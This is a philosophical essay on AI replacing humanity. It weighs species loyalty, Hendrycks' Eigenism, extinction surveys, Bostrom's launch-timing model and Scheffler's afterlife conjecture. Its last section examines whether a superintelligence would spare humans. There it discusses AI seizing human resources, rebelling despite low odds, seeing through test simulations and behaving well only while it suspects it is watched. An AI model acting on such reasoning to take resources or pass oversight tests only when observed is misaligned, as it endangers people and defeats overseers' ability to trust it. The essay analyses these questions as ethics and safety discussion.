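Larry Page accused Elon Musk of speciesism in 2015, at the party where Page reportedly praised digital life. Musk is said to have answered that yes, he was pro-human. Musk retold the story on 28 April 2026, as the first witness in his lawsuit against OpenAI, and Roytburg's *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (2026) took its headline from the story.

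Musk testified that he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans. According to Aaj News' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*, he said Page replied that this would be fine as long as artificial intelligence survived, and called him a speciesist for caring more about humans than about AI. Musk added that OpenAI exists because of that remark. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) calls this an "oft-told story". It is also Musk's own account of a private argument, and telling it in the lawsuit helped him appear as humanity's defender.

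If Musk remembers the exchange correctly, he could have disagreed without being a speciesist. A visitor from another galaxy with no attachment to humans could also object to the killing of eight billion people. The charge of speciesism would fit better if Musk objected to humanity gradually dying out without machines killing anyone.

### Successors we could call our own

Scott Alexander says in *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that he can imagine futures that would put him on either side of the same dispute. In one, robots and cyborgs settle the galaxy, argue about politics and remember their human ancestors fondly. In another, an unconscious machine turns everything into paperclips, including the records of human history.

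Alexander would want successors to be conscious, to be separate individuals instead of a hive mind, and to have art, philosophy and curiosity. Even a paperclip-making AI would study physics, because that helps it make paperclips, but music may be an accident of how human brains developed, and an AI built solely for one goal might lack it. He doubts that humans will avoid the choice by merging with AI. People have never merged with earlier tools such as swords or laptops, and in chess, teams of a grandmaster and a computer beat computers alone for only about ten years, until the human no longer added anything.

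Most of these features would make a civilisation worth having wherever it came from. Aliens with no connection to us could be conscious and musical too. But remembering us fondly depends on a shared past, and it seems closer to what makes a successor *ours*.

Alexander still feels some resistance to being replaced, even by successors that have everything he asks for. He imagines an alien fleet coming to kill us and take Earth's resources. The aliens are more advanced than we are and have hopes and dreams, but he bets that even Page would want to stop them with a computer virus. He compares this to Native Americans not wanting English colonists to wipe them out, which he says nobody would call racist. He reasons that the aliens would violate our rights to life, liberty and property. He would be most willing to accept replacement by an AI that did not use force.

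So the fleet example does not show that we care about the species as such. To test whether we do, we can remove the violence from the example. Suppose the aliens will arrive in two hundred years, will not hurt anyone, and would get more out of the planet if it were empty. I do not think many people would feel obliged to stop having children for them.

 

Many people also find a slow change that they approve of easier to accept than a sudden one. English has changed so much since Chaucer that most readers need notes to understand him, but no generation felt that it had lost its language. Artificial minds could likewise join families, schools and town councils a few at a time, which would let humans form ties with them and stop adding more if something went wrong. Still, each generation might approve of successors slightly less like itself, until nothing was left that the first generation had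 cared about.

### Concern in proportion to connection

Hendrycks, who accuses utilitarians of endangering humanity, has proposed an alternative in which ties of this kind determine how much others count. Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, suggests that an agent should judge an outcome by adding up everyone's well-being, weighted by each being's connection to the agent:

S_u = Σ c_u(i) × w(i)

Here u is the agent's "identity pattern", which includes memories, values and relationships. w(i) is the well-being of being i, and c_u(i) is the share of the pattern that i carries. An egoist gives herself a weight of 1 and everyone else 0, while a utilitarian gives everyone the same weight.

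One way to calculate the weights is to break the pattern into separate pieces of information and divide the credit for each piece equally among all who carry it. Suppose 60 per cent of Ana's pattern is unique to her, 30 per cent is shared with her sister alone, and 10 per cent is shared with billions of people. Ana's weight is then about 0.75, her sister's is 0.15, and a stranger's is almost zero.

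Hendrycks estimates the weights for a representative person:

| Being | Weight of each | Weight of the whole group |
|---|---|---|
| Oneself | 0.577 | 0.577 |
| Only child | 0.085 | 0.085 |
| Close AI companion, if sentient | 0.070 | 0.070 |
| Best friend | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| Family dog | 0.0038 | 0.0038 |
| Foreign strangers (7.8 billion) | 6.3 × 10^-13 | 0.0049 |

The AI companion therefore counts about fourteen times as much as all foreign strangers combined, and the dog counts nearly as much as that whole group. Hendrycks calls the figures illustrative and thinks the need to cooperate gives us stronger reasons not to harm strangers. But the method itself gives strangers little weight. Billions of people share whatever all humans have in common, so it adds very little to the weight of any one of them. Eigenism supports loyalty to one's own circle, which may include machines, and gives very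 little support to loyalty to the species.

Hendrycks bases public decisions on the pattern of a whole community, including its laws, history and mutual trust. He argues that the mayor of Chicago should not sell the city's parks to buy a supercomputer for a blissful AI with no part in the city's life. He thinks new minds should come to matter by taking up roles and forming relationships, and he would restrict their autonomy until they do. He contrasts this with flooding the world with billions of interchangeable agents.

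Hendrycks writes in his essay for AI Frontiers that Eigenism does not recommend replacing humans, but the formula does not guarantee this. Suppose humans carry the community's whole pattern and each has a well-being of 1, so the formula gives S = 1. Artificial minds that carry a fraction g of the pattern, and are each a hundred times as well off, then replace them. S becomes 100g, so replacement counts as an improvement whenever g is above 1 per cent. Hendrycks shows that adding a crowd of barely happy strangers would make the community worse off, but only because they are less happy than its existing members. With happier strangers, the same equation gives the opposite result. He suggests filtering out generic information, which would reduce g for minds that knew nothing of us, but not by much for curators that had absorbed a complete archive of human letters and memories.

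Adelstein makes a more basic objection in *Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible*. Sharing a favourite colour with someone is no reason to care more about her, and a parent should not rescue a stranger's child over his own because the stranger's child is more like him. Parents should also help their children for the children's sake, not because the children are partly them. These objections seem right. An adoptive mother does not love her daughter less for being unlike her. If living together for years gives humans and artificial minds a reason to care about one another, that reason is more likely to come from their relationship than from the information they have in common.

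### What loyalty can justify

Loyalty to one's own species is most convincing as a permission to favor it. A family may stay in its house even if selling it and giving away the money would do more good, and perhaps humans may similarly keep a modest share of the world.

Loyalty is harder to defend as a reason to give human well-being more weight. In the earlier example, a unit of resources produces 1 unit of well-being if it goes to humans and 1,000 if it goes to blissful minds. Someone who counted human well-being a hundred times as heavily would still have to give the resources to the blissful minds. Some parents would save their own child before a thousand strangers, but few people feel that strongly about a human stranger.

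Loyalty to our own species also gives a superintelligence no reason to agree with us. If humans may favour their own kind, artificial minds may favour theirs. An impartial judge could accept that humans do nothing wrong by looking after their own and still have no reason to favour them. To settle a dispute over land, humans and artificial minds would need a principle that both could accept, such as a fair share for each. Williams thought that shared principles might not tell us how to live with aliens, and that the best we could do might be a non-aggression pact.

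He also doubted that we should try to see things as the impartial judge does. He argued that anyone who felt all the suffering in the world would find it unendurable and want to annihilate the planet. Singer and Savulescu answered that the judge would take in the world's happiness as well. Grau doubts that this would console anyone who felt all that pain. But a judge can count suffering without feeling it, just as a doctor can decide whom to treat first without sharing her patients' pain.

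Williams's own theory of reasons makes it difficult to appeal to loyalty in the fade-out, where the last humans are content for the species to end. He held that a person has a reason to do something only if sound reflection could lead her to it from what she already cares about. Savulescu objects that on such a theory, people who did not care about their children would have no reason to care about them. Grau replies that reflection can change what people care about, so a man who loves his town's songs might come to want human singers after him. But if no amount of reflection would make the last humans want the species to continue, then on Williams's theory loyalty gives them no reason to continue it.

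### What people say about extinction

Parfit thought most people would underrate the difference between a catastrophe that kills nearly everyone and one that kills everyone. Schubert, Caviola and Faber tested this in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019). In a preliminary survey of 183 Americans, 78 per cent called human extinction bad. The researchers then gave 1,251 people in Britain and 855 in the United States one of five versions of a question at random. In the basic version, people ranked three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, one that kills 80 per cent of people, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked them in that order also said whether the difference between the first two or the last two was greater. The researchers counted those who chose the last two as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

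The other four versions changed the victims or the harm, or added information about the future. The table gives the share who found extinction uniquely bad.

| Version | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| People die | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% |
| People become unable to have children | 47% | 29% |
| A reminder about the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| A long and wonderful future if humanity survives | 77% | 67% |

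Among 196 Oxford students, the share rose from 37 per cent in the basic version to 77 per cent in the version with the wonderful future. The sterility version is closest to the fade-out because nobody dies early, although nobody chooses the outcome. It clearly raised the share in Britain, but the smaller rise in the United States could be due to chance.

*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports more recent surveys of two American samples and one Chinese sample. In these too, most people thought extinction would be bad: 66 to 70 per cent of each sample said that extinction within a century would be bad, 7 to 9 per cent said it would be good, and the rest said neither. On average, people thought a painless extinction would be less bad than a painful one, but still bad.

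It is unclear how much people would give up to prevent extinction. In one American sample, 63 per cent agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be society's highest priority. When the other American sample ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth, behind issues such as healthcare and law and order but ahead of transport and car crashes.

These answers reveal little about loyalty to humans as opposed to artificial successors. In the version with the wonderful future, Schubert and colleagues told participants that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture forever. In the surveys by Coleman and colleagues, one of the reasons people endorsed most strongly was the loss of all human progress. Artificial minds could preserve that knowledge and continue that progress. To test for loyalty to humans, a survey would have to ask people to compare two equally happy futures,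 one with humans and one with machines.

### Judgements with a suspicious origin

If such a survey found that nearly everyone preferred the human future, critics could say this was only bias. Singer (2004), in *Outsiders*, observes that many of the groups people treat as morally significant vary with time and place, and that thinkers in different periods found it obvious that they owed more to people of their own race or religion. The fact that putting humans first feels obvious is therefore weak evidence that it is right.

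A suspicious origin is not enough to discredit a judgement. Evolution probably also gave us our love for our children and our hatred of pain, and Singer's own ethics relies on the badness of pain. A more useful test is whether we would have the feeling even if it were misleading. Groups whose members stuck together would have done well whether or not outsiders mattered less, so our feeling that humans matter more is poor evidence that an impartial judge should prefer them. Someone who favours humans only because they are her own kind isn't claiming that an impartial judge should do the same. The origin of her loyalty therefore undermines it much less, just as a mother need not love her son less after reading about evolution.

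The experiments also complicate the charge of bias. In both the British and the American samples, people who did better on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad, which suggests that this judgement is not just a gut reaction. People were also more likely to find extinction uniquely bad when the species was zebras rather than humans. Schubert and colleagues think this is because we feel more strongly for human victims and so focus on their deaths. If they are right, our bias towards humans makes us care about the people who would die, and may distract us from the survival of the species.

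Someone who worries that her loyalty to humans is a prejudice could ask what she would think of the same loyalty in a machine. If an artificial mind wanted its kind to continue and was willing to leave humans a fair share, she should be able to respect that. If she would consider the machine's loyalty a threat but her own a virtue, she has reason to suspect that hers is a prejudice.

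## What individual people stand to gain or lose

A man can think that loyalty to his species is a prejudice, see nothing irreplaceable about humanity, and still not want to die. He expects the rest of his life to be good for him, and that gives him a self-interested reason to go on living. A superintelligence that did his job better would not remove that reason, but it might change how much he has to look forward to.

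### What death takes away

In *Death*, Nagel (1970) gave the modern form of the usual answer to Epicurus, that death harms people by depriving them of further life. On this "deprivation account", how bad it would be for Ana to die at seventy depends on how good her remaining years would have been. The loss can be bad for her even if she never notices it, just as a man whose friends ridicule him behind his back is unfortunate even if he never finds out.

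Nagel sets aside the value a life has for other people and asks only what it is worth to the person living it. He has in mind very general goods, such as perceiving, wanting, doing and thinking. He holds that experience itself is valuable enough that life can be worth living even when its bad parts outweigh its good ones. A pensioner watching the rain from a bus has all these goods even though nobody needs her to be there.

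A person can survive, and even be content, and still be badly off. Nagel says almost everyone would be indifferent between dying now and falling into a coma that ends in death twenty years later. He also imagines an intelligent adult whose brain injury leaves him with the mind of a contented baby. The man doesn't mind, and a carer satisfies his few desires, but something terrible has happened to him. So a superintelligence that kept people happy by simplifying their minds would be harming them.

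Bernard Williams, who defended loyalty to the species, described a different reason to live in his 1973 essay "The Makropulos Case". We have many desires only on the assumption that we will be alive. A woman wants a warm coat next winter if she will be alive to feel the cold, but wanting the coat gives her no reason to stay alive. Williams called a desire "categorical" if it does not depend on that assumption. If she wants to finish writing her novel, that desire gives her a reason to stay alive, because she can't finish it if she is dead.

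Ana's wish to play a Bach suite from beginning to end is categorical, and it has nothing to do with being useful. But some people want to be useful more than anything else. A malaria researcher may learn that a superintelligence has designed a perfect vaccine. She will be glad, but she will also have lost the work she lived for. On Williams's account, she needs something new to want. Nagel's account is more reassuring, because it implies that she would still lose a great deal by dying, even while she had no idea what to do with herself.

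### Fourteen hundred years

The largest benefit a superintelligence could offer people alive today is a longer life. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when it would be best to launch one, considering only the interests of people who already exist. He compares them to a patient with heart disease deciding whether to have a dangerous operation. Doing nothing is also dangerous, because about 170,000 people die every day.

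His simplest model compares launching immediately with never launching. Without superintelligence, people have 40 years left on average. With it, medicine could keep everyone's risk of death as low as that of a healthy twenty-year-old, about 0.07 per cent a year, which gives a life expectancy of roughly 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when

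(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97 per cent.

This threshold depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If a successful launch gave people 60 years instead of 40, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 per cent, or 67 per cent if life also became twice as good. The threshold also depends on age. If a superintelligence would add 20 years to every life, Ana, who has perhaps 15 years left, would gain on average at any risk below 57 per cent, while a twenty-year-old with 60 years left would gain only at risks below 25 per cent. Bostrom concludes that people who are old, ill or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable.

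People could also wait while researchers made the launch safer. Suppose the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, so that waiting a year lowers it by 2 percentage points. But 2.5 per cent of people die during that year, and four in five of them would have had long lives after an immediate launch. Those lost lives also amount to 2 per cent of everyone, so waiting the full year gains almost nothing, and the best delay is about eight months. The table gives more results from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

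| Risk of killing everyone at the start | Best delay if the risk falls 1% a year | If it falls 10% a year | If it falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years |

In the model, an immediate launch is best at a 50 per cent risk if safety research is slow, because most people would die before the risk fell very far. But if people care less about years that are further away, with a discount of 3 per cent a year, the best delay becomes 29 years.

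An average can also be misleading when one possible outcome is an extremely long life. If the launch carries a 96 per cent risk of killing everyone, life expectancy after it is still 56 years, compared with 40 without it, even though everyone would almost certainly die. Bostrom acknowledges that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them on the spot. When he gives later years somewhat less weight, the best delays generally get longer, but not dramatically. He adds that the analysis does not support any particular policy by itself, since it leaves out future generations and much else.

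In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström doubts that the model captures what even living people want. He thinks most of them would be appalled by the offer of a thousand-year life in exchange for a substantial risk that AI kills everyone in 2030. Many, like him, care about future generations. Bostrom considers people's concern for others, but only for those already alive, and he expects it to roughly cancel out because the young and the old care about each other.

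People who care only about their own survival may endanger humanity. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) finds that deploying AGI with a few per cent risk of extinction could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept an even higher risk. Safer AI might give them a reason to launch sooner, so better safety techniques would not always make extinction less likely.

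### Time without anything that needs doing

Perhaps nobody would enjoy living for 1,400 years. Williams took the title of his essay from a play about Elina Makropulos, whom an elixir has kept at the age of forty-two for three hundred years. She has become bored and cold, and she refuses the next dose. Williams thought anybody who lived for ever with a recognisably human character would end up like her, because their categorical desires would eventually run out.

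Elina's circumstances were unusual, though. Everyone around her grew old and died, whereas Ana could spend the centuries with her sister. People probably get bored at different ages, and someone who gets bored at nine hundred has still had more than eight hundred good years. Bostrom also considers the idea that a life is like a cup that is full at about seventy, and suspects it seems plausible mainly because old age now brings pain and loneliness. Even so, in one study of hospital patients aged eighty or over, more than two-thirds would give up at most a month of their next year in return for excellent health.

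People could get bored sooner if nothing needed doing. In his 2024 book *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom distinguishes the end of paid work from a deeper redundancy that also affects private life. Nobody would need to jog if a pill kept them fit, or to study Portuguese if a machine could put the language straight into their brain.

How much people would lose depends on what makes a life meaningful. Danaher divides theories of meaning into three groups. Subjectivists think a life is meaningful if it satisfies the person living it, so someone who remained satisfied would lose no meaning. Objectivists think a person has to achieve something of real value, such as reducing suffering, making a discovery or creating beautiful art. That will be hard if machines have already cured the diseases and made the discoveries. Hybrid theories require both achievement and satisfaction. Superintelligence threatens meaning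 most on the objectivist view, although few people have ever made a major discovery.

Danaher's 2019 book *Automation and Utopia* takes this threat to meaning seriously and looks for an answer in games, where players choose goals that nobody needs to achieve. Golfers, for example, try to hit a ball into a hole when it would be much easier to walk over and drop it in. *Deep Utopia* also includes invented goals among the things that could fill a life, along with pleasure, rich experience, activities done for their own sake, and ties to other people and to traditions. According to Häggström, Bostrom argues that life could remain meaningful even in quite extreme conditions of this kind, though he suspects that most readers will react to the scenarios with something closer to "yuck".

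People clearly keep doing some things even when there is an easier alternative. A railway runs to the top of Snowdon, the highest mountain in Wales, and many people walk up anyway. But a lifeboat crew could not get the same satisfaction from rescuing actors, because they want to save someone who would otherwise drown. If machines prevent every drowning, no game can give them that. A superintelligence might alter their brains to give them a strong sense of purpose anyway, but Nagel's example of the injured man is a reason to doubt that this would restore what they had lost.

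It is harder to automate the role a person plays for someone who needs them in particular. Suppose Ana's sister wants to see Ana on Sundays. She might come to prefer a machine, but unless she does, a machine can't take Ana's place just by being better company.

People who live for their work might lose a great deal, and some might never recover. For most people, losing their work would make life less good but not worse than death. Similarly, most people lose their main occupation when they retire, but they seldom stop wanting to live.

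### The last generation could last a long time

Nagel's account explains why death is bad for Ana, but it gives nobody a reason to create someone to replace her, because people who are never born lose nothing and have no categorical desires to frustrate.

So humanity could die out even if everyone alive got everything they could want for themselves. Suppose that eight billion people have Bostrom's life expectancy of 1,400 years, with the same small risk of death every year, and that nobody has another child. Nearly three billion of them would still be alive after 1,400 years, and about six million after 10,000. The last person would probably die about 32,000 years after the last birth.

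### The asteroid and the empty nursery

Scheffler's *The Afterlife* (2012) offers a way to connect the two kinds of survival. By "afterlife" he means only that other people go on living after we die. He asks us to imagine living a normal lifespan but knowing that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after our death. He thinks hardly anyone would be indifferent just because they would already be dead. A cancer researcher would probably lose motivation, because a cure may be decades away, and even one discovered tomorrow would not help people for long. Composers would lose their future listeners, and people who keep up a tradition would have nobody to hand it on to.

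Much of our horror at the asteroid is about the violent deaths of people we love. Scheffler sets those deaths aside by turning to P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which no baby has been born anywhere for more than twenty-five years. Nobody has to die early, yet the characters become apathetic and lose interest even in sex. Scheffler assumes only that people in such a world would lose confidence in the value of many of their activities. He calls this assumption the "afterlife conjecture".

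He then points out that this is odd, because everyone now alive will die before very long and world leaders don't treat that as a crisis. If we would regard universal infertility as a catastrophe, then in some respects it matters more to us that strangers come into existence than that we and everyone we love survive.

Scheffler thinks this shows the limits of our egoism, and the researcher is concerned for future patients. But having work that seems worth doing is also good for *her*. If she can have it only when there will be people after her, she has a self-interested reason to want those people to exist.

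Scheffler's conjecture is hard to test. He admits that it is speculation, and a novelist's depiction of despair is not evidence of how people would behave. Gray (2017), in *Scheffler's "Afterlife Conjecture" is Not That Compelling*, argues that value and meaning might survive both scenarios. People might also move from one worthwhile activity to another. The researcher, for example, could nurse the sick, whose pain would matter just as much if they were the last people on Earth.

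The characters in James's novel expected humanity to go on, then learned it would not, so their despair might be mostly disappointment. Scheffler doubts this, because he thinks people who grew up knowing they were the last generation would lack confidence in their activities from the start. In the gentle fade-out, however, people also choose to stop, whereas the asteroid and the infertility give them no choice. A couple who decide to close their restaurant may feel differently about its last night than a couple whose landlord evicted them.

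A superintelligence would weaken Scheffler's argument further. It might cure cancer within the researcher's lifetime, so that she no longer needed successors to finish the job. Long life would also make people need successors less. Scheffler says that people try to extend themselves into the future through traditions and communities because they will not live to see it themselves. He adds that only survival could give us everything we want, and that survival is not an option. It would partly be an option for people with 1,400 years ahead of them.

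He also suggests that we find it comforting to leave behind people who know us. The future then seems like a party we had to leave early rather than a gathering of strangers. In the long-lived last generation, someone who died at the average age would leave nearly three billion people behind. Only those who died near the end would leave almost no one.

### Successors who are not human

Danaher accepts Scheffler's view that our lives depend on successors for much of their meaning, but argues that the successors need not be human. In the infertile world of James's novel, which has no artificial minds, even people who had never wanted children would despair, so biological descent cannot be what they miss. Danaher thinks they miss beings who live roughly as we do, with similar values, and who will carry on with science, art and the relief of suffering, all of which robots could do.

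To support this, Danaher changes the asteroid case. In his version, the next generation will consist entirely of artificial beings like Data, the android in *Star Trek*, and a computer virus will destroy them all thirty days after your death. He expects you to feel much the same despair, and he takes this to show that we could be just as invested in artificial successors.

His example does suggest that we could care what happened to them. It doesn't show that they would be a full replacement, since most of us would also be upset if a virus were about to kill every elephant. A better test would be to add artificial minds to James's infertile world and ask whether its people would enjoy books and music again. A writer might, because he would have readers, but a couple who had longed for a baby of their own might not feel much better.

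Danaher argues that our successors should have abilities within the human range or slightly beyond it, because beings that differed drastically from us might stop caring about our projects. A superintelligence would therefore be a poor successor, even if it completed our work in physics, but the artificial minds in the fade-out would qualify.

Danaher also discusses the philosopher Mark Johnston's objection that Scheffler turns life into a Ponzi scheme. Such a scheme pays each round of investors with money from the next, so it collapses when no new investors join. If every generation gets its meaning from the one after it, the last generation will get none. Danaher doubts that the troubles of a very distant generation could make our lives meaningless, but he takes the objection as a reason to want successors who will last. Machines that need neither air nor water could leave for other stars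 before the sun makes Earth uninhabitable.

People who want successors to give their own lives meaning may therefore have more reason to want artificial ones than human ones. Danaher is happy for both kinds to exist, and doesn't conclude that people should stop having children. But if he is right, Scheffler's cases give us a reason not to be the last thinking beings, which is much weaker than a reason not to be the last humans.

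### Choosing allies

Some people who want AI to arrive sooner feel much more loyalty to people alive now than to the human species, which includes everyone who might ever be born. They also argue that if morality is a matter of forming useful alliances, living people would do better to ally themselves with future AIs than with unborn humans, because the AIs will be far more powerful than any biological descendants. AIs that arrive ten years earlier might also cure a disease that would otherwise kill someone alive today.

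The argument is right that Ana has little to gain from people born in three hundred years, unless she expects to be alive then. But it relies on power being a reason to trust an ally, when power is just as much a reason to be careful. A superintelligence could take her garden away from her, which her niece's baby will never be able to do. Since she has nothing the superintelligence needs, she would be relying on its goodwill. She would have very little security in the alliance, because it could leave and she could not.

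People who expect to live for thousands of years might also want more humans for political reasons. They have an interest in hospitals that treat human bodies and laws that protect human property, and if nobody has children, fewer and fewer people will share that interest. Once only six million people are left, they will put up less resistance to a proposal to turn the last hospital into a data centre than eight billion would have. This reason is only as strong as the influence humans gain from their numbers, and against a superintelligence they might gain none.

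Ana can support both medical AI and her niece's wish for a baby. The two conflict only if there are too few resources for both, or if safety requires delaying the AI until it is too late to save her. In the second case, humanity's future could depend on people who would not live to see it.

### Is self-interest enough?

Self-interested reasons are usually enough for someone deciding whether to go on living, though people who say that humans would have "only" such reasons to exist tend to make this sound disappointing. Ana takes her blood-pressure pills for her own sake, whether or not an artificial mind would get more out of the coming year. Her reason does not depend on the total view being false or on humanity being irreplaceable.

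Self-interest is less persuasive to others. A stranger has reason to want Ana to get another year only if her well-being matters to him or he is morally required to consider it. Under most moral theories, her well-being matters, but so does everyone else's, including that of any artificial minds that want her garden.

Self-interest can keep the species going only if enough people want children for themselves. Long lives would make this much easier, provided that medicine kept people fertile. With a life expectancy of 1,400 years, a steady population of eight billion would need about 5.7 million births a year, or one for every 1,400 people, compared with roughly 130 million births a year now. If too few people wanted children, self-interest would give the others no reason to make up the difference, unless they needed human successors in the way Scheffler thinks we do.

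## Whether a superintelligence would have reason to keep humans

A superintelligence could understand all of Ana's reasons to stay alive without sharing any of them. If it controls the land and energy that humans need, their future may depend on whether it has its own reasons to leave them some. It might find humans useful, it might think it ought to keep them, or its makers might have trained it to care about them.

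In 2023 James Miller and three co-authors published an open letter asking a future superintelligence to spare humanity, and Chakrabarti (2025) revised and extended it. Both letters appeal mainly to the superintelligence's own interests, because they assume it neither loves nor hates humans but could use their atoms for something else. Chakrabarti hopes the text will end up in AI training data.

One objection is that a superintelligence would already have thought of all these arguments. The letters acknowledge this and ask it to work out the best case for humanity itself. The letters might have more effect on an earlier, less capable AI that influences its successors' goals. Either way, the arguments are worth examining because a superintelligence might act on good ones without reading any letter.

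### Trade

The letters ask the superintelligence to respect human property and to trade. Two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything, a principle economists call comparative advantage. Suppose that in an hour the superintelligence can make 1,000 chairs or 100,000 lamps, while a human workshop can make one chair or ten lamps. The superintelligence gives up 100 lamps for each chair it makes, while the workshop gives up only ten. If the superintelligence trades the workshop 50 lamps for each chair, both are better off.

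The principle of comparative advantage compares trading with leaving each other alone, but a superintelligence could also take the humans' resources. If humans make one chair an hour in a workshop, and the superintelligence could use the workshop's land and electricity to make five, it would lose four chairs an hour by letting them stay, even if they gave it every chair they made. Similarly, horses could still pull ploughs after tractors arrived, but many farmers had better uses for the fields that grew the horses' hay.

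*Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* concludes that an AI would trade with humans who were already protected from it, but that trade would not make unprotected humans any safer. In one of its examples, the AI has so much to gain from taking the humans' resources that it would rebel even if its chance of success were one in fifty thousand.

Trade also requires the parties to make and keep agreements. The discussion of *Comparative advantage and AI* points out that people and mosquitoes would both gain if people supplied stored blood in return for never being bitten. Mosquitoes cannot make such an agreement, so people kill them. Humans could negotiate with a superintelligence, but it would have little reason to keep its word if they could not enforce the agreement. European settlers in America bought some land from its inhabitants but took far more.

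The letters also include an offer to keep producing training data and a request for a few centuries to find another way to be useful. In the gentle fade-out, machines already do everything at least as well as humans. Humans could still sell things that buyers want because a human made them, just as people pay more for a hand-knitted jumper. But a superintelligence would pay extra for human work only if it cared who did it.

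### Something to learn from humans

Chakrabarti suggests that a superintelligence could study humans to learn about evolved species, in case it meets others, and that human thinking might complement its own. Among billions of people, a few might have ideas unlike any it would have had.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who mostly expect a superintelligence to kill everyone, doubt that it would keep humans out of curiosity or historical interest. They argue in *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?* that it could learn about the world without anything like human curiosity, just as chess programs win without feeling determined. Even if it valued interesting things, it could almost certainly make something more interesting from the matter and energy humans use. If it wanted a record of its history, it could store a description of everyone's brain.

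A superintelligence that needed living humans to study might not treat them well. A geneticist keeps thousands of fruit flies without considering how they would prefer to live. If the superintelligence wanted to know how humans behave when they are hungry or afraid, it would have a reason to keep some of them hungry or afraid.

The letters add that humans might become useful in some way nobody has thought of yet, and that keeping them now could take fewer resources than bringing them back later. This might persuade a young superintelligence with a great deal to learn. But the argument weakens as the superintelligence learns more, and it could keep the same option open with frozen embryos and good records. Embryos would serve a machine that wanted the option for itself, even though they would not have worked as insurance against machines being unconscious.

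These reasons also support keeping only a small population. *An appeal to AI superintelligence*, a reply to the 2023 letter, argues against preserving humanity. It accepts some of these reasons for keeping some humans, but not for keeping anything like the present number.

### The price of sunlight

Even a weak reason to keep humans might be enough if keeping them cost very little. Suppose the superintelligence builds a Dyson sphere around the Sun. To keep Earth habitable, it would have to leave a gap for the light that now reaches us. At Earth's distance d, sunlight spreads over a sphere with an area of 4πd². Earth, with radius r, blocks a disc with an area of πr². The share of the Sun's output that Earth receives is therefore

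πr² / 4πd² = (6.4 × 10^6)² / (4 × (1.5 × 10^11)²) ≈ 4.5 × 10^-10,

or about 4.5 parts in 10 billion. Someone with 170 billion dollars who gave up the same share would lose about 77 dollars. If the superintelligence also had the energy of other stars, Earth's share of its income would be smaller still.

The abundance of resources elsewhere in the solar system would not by itself give a superintelligence a reason to leave Earth alone, even if it would lose little by doing so, though some people conclude that it would. A billionaire doesn't send 77 dollars to a stranger just because he wouldn't miss it. He could afford about 2.2 billion gifts of that size, but he could do more than 2.2 billion different things with 77 dollars, so the stranger gets the money only if the billionaire wants him to have it.

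A superintelligence that wanted to keep humans could keep everyone alive with a small part of Earth's own energy, so the size of the solar system would hardly matter. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need about 800 billion watts, roughly a two-hundred-thousandth of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

A superintelligence might be easily satisfied and not want all the sunlight, but developers train AI to keep trying when a problem is hard because persistent systems are more useful. They would probably replace one that settled for a little power and did nothing. Even if most superintelligences were easily satisfied, a single ambitious one could close the gap in the sphere unless the others stopped it.

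A superintelligence would have more to lose by sparing humans at the beginning, when it had only Earth to work with. Its first factories might need the land that humans live on, and humans might try to switch it off or build a rival. So humans could be in the most danger before it became overwhelmingly powerful.

### The chance of being watched

Sparing humans would require so little of a superintelligence that even an unlikely danger to itself could give it reason to do so. The letters mention several such dangers. Its makers might have hidden code in it that will disable it if it attacks them. It might also be in a computer simulation that humans are running to test whether they can trust it. People who survive the arrival of superintelligence may well want to simulate that period many times, so a machine that seems to be living through it should take seriously the possibility that it is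 in a simulation.

Let p be the probability that somebody powerful is watching and will punish the superintelligence for killing humans, and q the probability that somebody will punish it equally for sparing them. If the punishment costs it a share L of its resources, and sparing humans costs it only Earth's sunlight, it should spare them when

(p − q) × L > 4.5 × 10^-10.

If the punishment would cost it everything, so that L is 1, p has to exceed q by only about one in 2.2 billion.

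Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?* that developers could not fool a superintelligence with simulations of their own. When it reached the real world, it would see that this was the first place to contain an explanation of its existence. It might still suspect that more advanced beings were simulating the whole universe, but it would have no particular reason to think those beings cared what happened to humans.

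If the superintelligence knew nothing about these beings, p and q would be equal and the argument would fail. But it might know a little. People who fear AI have an obvious motive to test whether a machine would kill them, and it is harder to think of anyone who would run a simulation to make sure that it did. So p may be slightly larger than q, which could be enough for the argument to work. The argument assumes that the superintelligence takes such tiny probabilities seriously, which many sensible people do not. It also gives the superintelligence a reason only to do whatever would pass the test, and only as long as it suspects it is being tested.

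The letters also suggest that a superintelligence might be mistaken about its own goals, because training could have given it goals it has not noticed. It would then have reason to wait before doing anything it could not undo. But it would presumably study itself, and this reason would disappear once it was sure what it wanted.

### A reputation among equals

A superintelligence might have to deal with others as powerful as itself, such as rival AIs or alien civilisations. If it killed its makers and took their property, the others might not trust it. Chakrabarti warns in a letter that aliens may already have picked up our radio signals, and could notice if the humans they later met were recent copies.

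Keeping humans would reassure rival AIs or aliens only if they took it as evidence of how the superintelligence would treat them. A business partner who hears that a man cheated his last partner will be careful. She may not be if she hears that he cleared an ants' nest out of his kitchen, because the ants could neither help nor harm him. Rival AIs would want to know how the superintelligence treats parties that can retaliate, and its treatment of humans is poor evidence of that. Aliens who had evolved might care more, since they could see themselves in the humans' position.

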